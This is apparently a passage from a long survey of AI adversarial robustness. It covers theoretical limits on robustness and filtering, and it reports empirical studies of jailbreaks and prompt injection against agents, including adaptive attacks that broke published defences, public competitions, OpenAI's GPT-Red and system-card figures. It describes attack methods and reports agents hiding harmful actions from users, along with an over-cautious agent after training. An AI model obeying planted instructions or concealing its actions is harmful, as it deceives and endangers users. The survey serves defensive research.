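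Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and each leans by 0.03. One alone is nearly useless, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, so the average is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06, which is tiny compared with the noise in any one feature, moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only it scores 95% with or without the attack.

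No cleverer combination escapes the conflict. In 5% of ordinary cases the strong feature is wrong and only the weak ones point to the right label. A classifier with 99% accuracy can afford to fail on at most a fifth of these cases, so it must usually trust the weak features when the two disagree. Under attack they disagree in 95% of cases, and now the weak features are the misleading ones. The classifier gets at most a fifth of those cases right, which is 19% of the total. In general, if p is the reliability of the strong feature and δ the ordinary error rate,

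$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier that accepts 96% ordinary accuracy can therefore reach at most 76% under attack.

The example assumes that no feature is both perfectly reliable and hard to alter. If the strong feature were always right, the conflict would disappear. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, which suggests that many real tasks have features that are both reliable and robust, although people score below machines on some benchmarks. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could even improve ordinary accuracy when training examples were scarce. Still, the conflict in the theorem's example comes from the task and would remain with unlimited data, which explains why more data may not remove the loss of accuracy that Bunzel measured in robust image classifiers.

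### How large a robust model has to be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked whether some models are fragile because they are too small. They measured fragility by the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change as its input moves. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions so closely that it has partly memorised random errors in the labels. Then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

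$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About n parameters are enough to memorise n examples, but to do so smoothly, with a small L, the model needs about nd.

The proof starts with a single smooth function, chosen before anyone sees the data. In high dimensions, such a function has almost the same value nearly everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match random labels of +1 and −1. The chance that it fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit.

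Bubeck and Sellke assume that the labels contain noise, that the parameters aren't enormous, and that the inputs satisfy an isoperimetric condition like the one for spheres. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends their law to data without that condition. The law shows only that size is necessary for robustness, so a huge model may still be fragile. It also doesn't cover a model whose training ends before it memorises the noise.

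Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust classifier for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call this "highly speculative". Robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The estimate depends on a guess at how many dimensions photographs effectively have, and it ignores the theorem's constants. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) works out those constants for one version of the theorem and puts a factor of ε/512 in front of the square root, where ε is how far the model's error falls below the noise. When ε is 0.1, the proved minimum is about 5,000 times lower than the simple formula suggests. The law is therefore stronger evidence that robust models must be large than it is for any particular size.

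### Rare bad behaviour in language models

Language models have their own theorems. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two imaginary authors, a badly behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with the rest. The text of a prompt is evidence about which author is at work. If a typical sentence by the bad author is e^β times likelier to come from that author than from the good one, each such sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds by e^β. To bring the model's behaviour within ε of the bad author's, on a scale from −1 to 1, an attacker needs a prompt of about

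$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences. If α is one in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.01, this comes to 2.7 sentences. Making the bad author a million times rarer would add only 1.4. Training that makes bad behaviour rare without eliminating it therefore gives little protection, if the model really works like this.

To test the idea, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Meta's Llama 2 to behave badly and fed its sentences to the original model. The original's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to the prediction. Safety training seemed to make the bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from the good, which raises β and shortens the prompt an attacker needs, though they left this as a conjecture.

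The retrained copy was only a stand-in, since nobody can extract a real "bad author" from a model. The theorem also assumes that this author stays bad and recognisable whatever the prompt contains. A model that became more cautious in response to hostile text would not fit the theory. Even in Wolf and colleagues' analysis, a model's early refusals make it harder to get the model to misbehave later.

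Prompt injection has a separate impossibility proof, in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. One step concerns how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at a model's internal activity. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

$$\frac{1}{2}(1-T)$$

where T is 0 if the activity looks the same for both and 1 if it never overlaps. Perfect separation requires T to equal 1. But at T = 0.9998 the best possible error rate is only one in 10,000, and for activity deep inside a model, the paper assumes some overlap and doesn't prove it.

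The paper also sets a very strict standard. A model fails if rewording a message without changing its meaning changes the probability of an action, such as using a tool, at all. A shift from 0.1% to 0.2% would count as a failure, even if nobody exploited it. The proof doesn't apply if software outside the model authorises the actions, as in CaMeL.

### Why filters cannot catch everything

Many companies filter the prompts that go into a model or the outputs that come out. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied filters that classify text by its meaning. One of their arguments uses Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour. A filter therefore can't recognise all malicious code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly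 apply to real ones, though detecting malware is difficult in practice too.

Their second argument applies to texts of limited length. Suppose a user can get a model to encrypt its answer with a code that the filter can't decode. Any output could then be an encrypted forbidden text, so a filter required to be certain has to block everything or allow everything. This argument requires a model that can encrypt the answer correctly. A provider could also refuse to release unreadable text, which would inconvenience some honest users, or inspect the prompt for the request to encrypt.

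Neither precaution helps when each part of a harmful answer is harmless on its own. A user who knows how the parts fit together can ask for several ordinary functions in separate conversations and combine them into ransomware. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend access controls and user monitoring in addition to filters. These measures are better suited to jailbreaks than to prompt injection.

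*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter much weaker than its model can't always catch harmful prompts. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle and uses the result in place of the random choices that go into writing an innocent prompt, so the finished prompt looks innocent too. The model has enough time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the request, but the filter doesn't. A filter as powerful as the model could also solve the puzzle, but it would need as much computing power to run, and someone would have to make sure it was safe.

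The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, and that there are many different innocent prompts. More importantly, it shows only that filtering fails for at least one model. That model is built to look for puzzles in its prompts, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived. An ordinary assistant would need to be told to look for the puzzle, and a filter might notice that instruction. Ball and colleagues reply that security flaws which first seemed artificial have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on a small filter alone, but it doesn't show how often today's filters fail.

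*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a program that rewrites prompts before the model reads them can't remove every failure if it both preserves useful prompts and treats similar prompts similarly. The proof may not apply to real defences, which can treat two prompts very differently when only one word has changed.

### What a certificate guarantees

Robustness also has positive theorems, which certify that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. Randomized smoothing, the subject of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), works with any image classifier. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and has the classifier label them all. The most common label wins. If σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ the probability of the winning label and p₂ that of the runner-up, no change smaller than

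$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

can alter the result. For example, if σ is 0.5, p₁ is 99% and p₂ is 1%, the certified radius R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The guarantee works because moving the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies with it, and after a small move the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. The classifier gives the same labels in the overlap, so the winning label's share can fall only gradually. In the worst case, it falls from 99% to 50% when the picture has moved a distance of 1.16.

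Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to an image's values, each of which runs from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, three for each pixel. An attacker who must stay within a distance of 1.16 could change one of them from 0 to 1, or all of them by about 0.02 each. A sticker that turned ten by ten pixels from white to black would change 300 values from 1 to 0, a distance of about 17, which the certificate wouldn't cover.

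Stronger noise allows a larger radius, up to about 4σ according to *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), where σ is the noise level. In its tests on CIFAR-10, the average radius for correctly labelled images rose from 0.34 to 1.80 as σ increased from 0.12 to 3.00. But stronger noise also obscures more of the image, so the classifier makes more mistakes. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the label probabilities are estimated from a sample of noisy copies.

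A certificate of this kind doesn't cover a planted sentence. An attacker can't shift a word slightly the way they can shift brightness, and the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, since adding "not" can reverse a request while a complete rewording can leave it the same. More fundamentally, a certificate guarantees that the output will stay the same, but an email assistant's output often *should* change when someone adds a sentence. An assistant certified against any twenty added words would also ignore a supplier's honest correction to an invoice if it fell within that limit.

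*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses SmoothLLM, a defence that adapts smoothing to prompts. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and goes with the majority of the model's responses. If each altered copy has a 90% chance of failing as a jailbreak, a majority vote of three copies blocks the attack 97% of the time. The guarantee assumes that changing a few characters breaks the attack. That may be true of the gibberish strings that some automated searches produce, but an instruction in plain English usually still works with a few typing errors.

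### Image classifiers after years of adversarial training

Image classifiers show what is possible when researchers can define the attack exactly and train against it for years. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is now about 75%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, the robust models that Bunzel compared scored between 26% and 64% against attacks that could change each pixel by only half as much as on CIFAR-10.

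A model's measured robustness depends heavily on the threat model. When the limit on CIFAR-10 applies to the total change instead of the change to each pixel, one model in Bunzel's comparison gets 87.28% right under attack and 95.51% without one. The two limits allow different altered images, so a model's score under one limit can't be used to predict its score under the other. Protection can also end abruptly. Gilmer and colleagues note earlier evidence that errors reappear when changes are slightly larger than those used in training.

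Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used the effects of model size, data and computing power to predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off at around 90%. Human accuracy on the attacked images also seemed to peak near 90%, because some attacks changed the images enough to make the original labels wrong. If the limit is around 90%, today's best model is about 15 percentage points below it. The paper concluded that closing this gap through scale alone would be impractical.

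That record is consistent with both sides of the deployment debate, because adversarial training brought a large and lasting improvement but hasn't solved even this small task in nine years.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go seems an even better setting for building a robust AI. Two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The rules are exact, a program can generate as many practice games as it likes, and it learns by playing against an opponent that is trying to win. The strongest programs have been far better than any human for years.

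In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo, one of the best Go programs, in more than 97% of games at superhuman settings. The adversary trained by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring, and KataGo didn't notice the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The adversary wasn't good at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat it. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, the adversary won 72% of games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

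KataGo's developers added positions from these attacks to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training attackers and defenders in turn | 81% |
| A different kind of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

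Some of the defences stopped the known attacks and would have looked successful in a static test. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. The programs had learned to handle particular examples without learning the general point that a ring of stones can be captured.

These experiments are good evidence that great skill doesn't make a system robust, and that repeated adversarial training can leave a whole family of attacks open. They are weaker evidence that robustness is impossible, because the adversaries could practise at length against a program that never changed. A company can make such practice harder by limiting access to its model and updating it.

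### Attacks that are too costly to find

Most of the impossibility theorems show that a damaging input exists or that nobody can rule one out, but an attacker still has to find it. Encryption relies on the same kind of difficulty, since the key always exists but trying every key would take far too long. Shafahi and colleagues list the difficulty of finding attacks as one way around their theorem. A model could be safe enough for many uses if each successful attack cost millions of dollars to find.

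So far the searches in these studies have been fairly easy. Finding the *nearest* error in a neural network is extremely hard in general, but Gilmer and colleagues found nearby ones with a standard search of 1,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues could generate their harmful prompts with a modestly retrained model. The Go adversaries took a lot of computing to train, but once one of them had found the ring, a person could use it without any further computing.

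The comparison with encryption is too optimistic because attacks on AI assistants can be reused. Breaking one person's key usually doesn't reveal anyone else's, but one planted message may work on many copies of the same assistant. Suppose a criminal spends $200,000 finding a message that steals $50 from each user it fools. If it fools 10,000 people, the criminal receives $500,000 and makes a profit. If the company spots the fraud after 1,000 victims, the criminal receives $50,000 and loses money. Making attacks expensive to find can therefore protect ordinary commercial systems, especially if the company also detects them quickly.

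The argument is much weaker for weapons and power grids. A state preparing for war doesn't need an attack to be profitable, and could spend years looking for one to use only once. Cryptographers also base their confidence on specific mathematical problems that experts have tried to solve for decades. For AI models, the main evidence that attacks are expensive is that skilled people have tried and failed to find cheap ones, and a better search method could suddenly make attacks cheap.

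## Are AI agents getting harder to manipulate?

How hard it is to find an attack depends on the attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had looked almost perfect in their designers' own tests. Developers have since trained their leading models much more heavily to resist manipulation, but researchers have also built stronger attackers. A falling attack success rate can therefore mean that the defence has improved or only that the test used an outdated attack.

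### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Nasr and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker who could know how the defence worked, query the defended system many times and use plenty of computing power. They tested whether each defence would break and did not try to measure how much effort breaking it would take.

In their automated attacks, a program wrote several malicious messages, tried them on the system, scored the results and used the best messages to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising messages. In another, the researchers also retrained the attacking model on its scores to improve its attacks. More than 500 people tried to beat some of the same defences by hand in an online competition.

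The table gives the share of test cases in which the automated attacks worked.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | over 95% against each |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that flag suspicious text | PIGuard, Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 71% against PIGuard, over 90% against the others |
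| Hidden checks | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% against MELON, every case against Data Sentinel |

Static tests had made defences look much stronger. On AgentDojo, standard attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*).

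Keeping a defence secret helped little. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions, outside text must have prompted them, and MELON raises an alarm. The automated search beat MELON in 76% of cases without any details of the design, because some injections happened to work only in the first run, so they raised no alarm. When given the full design, it succeeded in 95%.

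Attacks described as "adaptive" involve very different amounts of effort. In the AutoDojo tests, Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack got past the Protect AI filter in 15% of scenarios and PIGuard in 28%. Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded over 90% of the time against Protect AI and 71% against PIGuard. Unlike the AutoDojo attacker, theirs saw the filter's confidence score after every attempt. The tests also differed in other ways, so this feedback may explain only part of the gap. A company that relied on the weaker test would have badly overestimated its filter's protection.

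On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human competitors succeeded in all of them. This comparison favors the humans, though, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded.

The study is stronger evidence that static testing is unreliable than that the leading models of 2026 are vulnerable. It tested add-on defences and specially trained research models. Its percentages can't be used to rank the defences because the benchmarks varied.

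### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was a three-week public competition in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen.

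In each scenario, the contestant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. Contestants could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause, which is more than a real outside attacker would usually know. The organisers also had developers switch off any filters around the models, and most models ran without extended reasoning before answering. But each attack had only one turn to work, so contestants could not gradually manipulate an agent over a long exchange.

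The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models look much weaker when success is counted by scenario.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success of a sample of winning attacks, replayed | 2.5% | 45% |

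Contestants made an average of about 325 attempts per scenario on Opus 4.5. If each attempt had had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one attempt would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios. That happened in only 35%, so the successes were probably concentrated in a few vulnerable scenarios, while hundreds of attempts failed in others. The scenario counts exclude four scenarios from a trial round. A company's risk may therefore depend more on the particular job it gives an agent than on the agent's average score.

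For every model, successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts, and contestants were still finding attacks that worked at the end of the contest. Some models' totals rose faster after someone found a method that others could reuse. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

In nearly all of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asks for a list of urgent emails, and a planted message makes the agent mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. Opus 4.5 hid about a quarter of its harmful actions. The published success rates therefore understate how often the agents took harmful actions. They also suggest that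 a user who reads only the agent's reply will miss many attacks.

More capable models were only slightly more robust. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31, which could easily arise by chance among 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Within the Claude family, larger models were more robust. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how developers train a model matters more than its general ability.

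Attacks that beat the strongest model, Opus 4.5, often worked on other models too. In the replayed sample, the 44 attacks that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, while attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. A hospital that used one company's model to check another company's agent would therefore have less protection than it might expect, because an attack that fooled the stronger model would often fool both.

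### How GPT-Red trains its own opponents

Competitions produce thousands of attacks, but a model can overfit to a collection of that size. To produce attacks on a much larger scale, OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a model that writes prompt injections (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI used self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents learn at the same time.

In a training round, the defender might be an email assistant doing an ordinary task for a user. When it opens an email, the training program pauses it and lets GPT-Red rewrite the body of the message. GPT-Red has a goal, such as obtaining a password, and can try out drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The defender then reads that version and continues the task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works and obeys the rules, which forbid changing anything a stranger could not reach. The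 defender earns a reward for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, because if resisting were enough, it could succeed by never reading email.

As defenders learn to resist one method, GPT-Red has to find another. Early attackers trained against only one defender tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many models. The training run used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

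Against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded far more often on scenarios from the 2025 competition than the human contestants had. It also got a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, as it had trained models since GPT-5.2 on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. In scenarios kept out of training, GPT-Red's success rate fell steadily across models from GPT-5.3 onward, to below 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. Human-written attacks from the 2025 competition no longer worked on GPT-5.6 at all. In one difficult class of direct attacks, the attacker imitates the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these attacks, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%.

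Results were weaker when OpenAI withheld more from training. It trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half of a set of attacks and tested it on the more successful half. It also withheld some collections of tasks and the entire field of agentic coding. In these tests, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. The attacks were unusually strong, so ordinary attackers would do worse, and grading errors made a perfect score impossible. But the gap between these results and the 4% suggests that some of what GPT-5.6 learned is specific to the attacks it trained on.

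Another weakness of the 4% figure is that GPT-Red was used both to train GPT-5.6 and to test it. The test scenarios were new to GPT-5.6, but it had already been trained against GPT-Red's usual methods of attack. A stricter test, like the one the retrained Go programs failed, would train a new attacker from scratch to attack GPT-5.6.

### When more training attacks do not help

A large collection of attacks can also be less useful for training than its size suggests. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks.

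*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a comparison between two copies of a model, in which the copy trained on more attacks did worse. Its worst result was 19 successful attacks on 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. Forty tasks are few, and the researchers deliberately chose ones where the original model was weak, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four comparisons. They think the extra attacks taught the model little because both attackers mostly reworded a few successful tricks. When they rewarded an attacker for finding new methods instead of new wording, and trained models on its attacks, at most 10% of adaptive attacks on the same 40 tasks succeeded against those models.

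Training can also make agents too cautious to be useful. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a user has told to change a password. The original model fetches the verification code from the user's messages and finishes the job. After ordinary training against prompt injection, the model stops and asks the user for the code, even though the user wanted no further questions. It has learned to avoid following instructions in outside text, even when the task requires it.

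Dhouib and colleagues reduce this problem by training the model to behave as it would if the injection weren't there. On AgentDojo, their method cut the success rate of attacks on Google's small Gemma model from 39.5% to 1%, and the model's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by only one percentage point. But they tested it only against static attacks, and MetaSecAlign had also looked nearly perfect on AgentDojo until somebody attacked it adaptively.

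### Gemini against attackers of different strength

In a November 2026 Google DeepMind study, Kurakin and colleagues varied the attacker instead of the training. They had several models run the same team of 16 attacking agents and counted the scenarios in which a target resisted the attacks. In a typical scenario, an agent has to book a tutoring session, and a planted message is meant to make it record a false blood-pressure reading. The attack counts as successful only if the agent uses the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended values.

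The table shows the percentage of 100 scenarios that each target resisted when the attackers had 150 queries per scenario.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
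| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

A developer who tested Argon only with the three Flash models would have found no weakness, but Argon's own attacks broke 13 scenarios within 150 queries and 34 within the full budget of 320. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights anyone can download, each resisted just 1% at full budget. These are capable models, so their results are further evidence that general ability doesn't automatically bring robustness.

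Stronger attackers seem to be better at managing the search for attacks as well as at writing them. Argon's agents abandoned weak ideas sooner and concentrated on promising ones. They were also better at making the action they wanted look like a necessary step in the user's task. Argon scored 87% on a separate test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 22% to 54% for four other models that Kurakin and colleagues tried as attackers. The researchers suspect that models that are better at hacking also tend to be better at prompt injection.

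The attackers could have been stronger, because in most runs Kurakin and colleagues did not let them add to their store of successful strategies. When Argon was the attacker and could add to an initially empty store after each success, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted only 5% of scenarios, compared with 35% when the store stayed empty. They did not report the same experiment with Argon as the target, so 66% may overstate how well Argon would resist an attacker that learns from one victim to the next.

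The study probably makes real attacks look easier than they are, for two reasons. First, the Gemini models ran without their usual outside defences. In a smaller trial with those defences on, a team of agents running GLM-5.3 broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash, though with only 25 queries per scenario. Second, most of the attackers' goals were harmless, and a model that refuses to send a password to a stranger may still make a blood-pressure entry. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals on purpose, to test whether a model ignores planted instructions rather than whether it recognises danger. This makes the study less useful for estimating the rate of theft, but it is a fair test for critical domains, where an action that looks routine, such as changing a patient's record, can do serious harm.

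### What the system cards report

Developers publish their own figures on attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The best rates are now very low, though each company calculates them differently.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
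| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by GPT-Red | about 0.05% of attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks hidden in outside material | 3.77% of attempts |
| Recent Gemini models | Attacks replayed from the 2025 competition | under 1% |

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its own test environments and do not estimate the chance of a real breach. In the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks, which arrived through emails, web pages and files, succeeded about 75 times as often as direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. An email assistant in an open environment has to withstand the indirect attacks.

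Claude's results have improved quickly. The Decoder reports that on the general test by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the 2025 competition, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, which came out in July. But 15 attempts is a small number. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the 2.0% rate would rise to about 35% after 320 attempts, close to the rate for Argon at its full budget. The true figure is probably lower, because in some scenarios almost every attack fails.

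The older Opus 4.6 shows this effect. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the measured rate was 78.6%. VentureBeat reports that safeguards reduced that rate to 57.1%, and that the same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. The coding result alone would not have warned a buyer how easily the model could be manipulated when it worked through a screen.

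The perfect browsing score for Opus 5 also needs careful interpretation. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what the model will encounter, zero successful attacks would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The strength of the attacker matters more. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of its browser extension, it used an attacker that combined techniques already known to work. This kind of test is adaptive and worth running, but it may miss techniques nobody has thought of yet.

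### Jailbreaks and the layers around a model

Developers have more ways to stop jailbreaks than prompt injections, because a jailbreaker is a customer whose requests they can study over time. Besides training models to refuse, they run classifiers on requests and answers. In early 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described classifiers trained on examples generated by a language model from written rules about what to allow. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals of ordinary requests by less than half a percentage point. When Anthropic invited the public to attack the system that February, four people still got through all eight levels of the challenge.

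OpenAI now uses several layers of defense against misuse. It says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers check the model's internal activity for misuse that gets past the refusals, and the company looks for suspicious accounts afterwards. It has also improved how its safeguards use context from multiple conversations. That could help against users who split a harmful project into innocent-looking parts, a tactic Glukhov and colleagues warned about.

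Layers of defense multiply protection only if they fail independently. Suppose a classifier stops 90% of the jailbreaks that Astra doesn't refuse. If the two layers were independent, 0.85% of attempts would succeed. But an attacker can look for a message that gets past both, and Nasr and colleagues found such messages for prompt injection, even against several filters combined. Layers still make the attacker's problem harder, and each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice the account.

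Jailbreak results also depend on how models are tested. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested closed commercial models for the technology company Cisco, using both single messages and longer conversations. The models ranked differently on the two tests, so a buyer who looked only at single-message results could choose the model that is easiest to jailbreak through repeated attempts in a conversation. GPT-Red has so far had less training on long exchanges and jailbreaks than on prompt injection. Anthropic has paused releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, which shows that at least one leading developer does not regard the problem as solved.

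### Last year's attackers and this year's

Models have clearly become better at resisting old attacks. The competition entries that beat every model in 2025 rarely or never work on GPT-5.6 or recent Gemini models. An attacker who copies a published injection will probably fail against these models, which matters a lot because many real attackers do little more than copy.

It is less clear whether defences are catching up with *current* attackers. Google's figures offer a rough check because they include tests of each Gemini model against itself. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted the attack in 17% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 82%, 3.8 Flash in 73% and Argon in 87%. Resistance rose sharply between 3.6 and 3.7 Flash but showed no steady trend afterwards. Four models from one company can't settle the question, and Argon is a different class of model from the Flash series. But these results are much less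 encouraging than Argon's perfect scores against weaker attackers.

OpenAI's best result may have the same bias. The company built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, so the success rate below 4% measures GPT-5.6 against an attacker based on its predecessor, although that attacker had extensive special training. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, which will then help train the next model. If so, OpenAI's defences could keep pace with attackers who have similar tools, but the method doesn't ensure that the defences will become stronger than the attacks.

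The best models have become harder to attack, and doing so now takes a strong attacking model and often hundreds of queries. Google DeepMind (2025) described making attacks harder as its aim, since it did not expect any model to be completely immune. The added difficulty should deter casual criminals more than a foreign intelligence service. Attackers can also sometimes succeed without access to the strongest models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which anyone can run without restrictions, each broke about 3% of Argon's scenarios within 150 queries.

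A deployed model also becomes easier to manipulate over time as attacking models improve. The same Gemini 3.8 Flash model resisted attacks in 73% of scenarios when it was also the attacker, but in 34% when Argon was. A hospital or an army that keeps a model for several years will face attackers using tools that did not exist when it tested the model. It would need to repeat its red-teaming whenever a much stronger attacking model becomes available, as well as when it changes its own system.

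## How attacks have fared in tests on cars, medicine, weapons and infrastructure

Most tests of agents stop once the model has taken a wrong action. In a critical domain, whether that action hurts anyone depends on what happens next. A driver may brake, a doctor may disagree with the model, or a valve may open automatically. Attackers' access also varies by domain, since far more people can put up a sign beside a road than can alter the picture on a surgeon's screen.

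### Altered road signs

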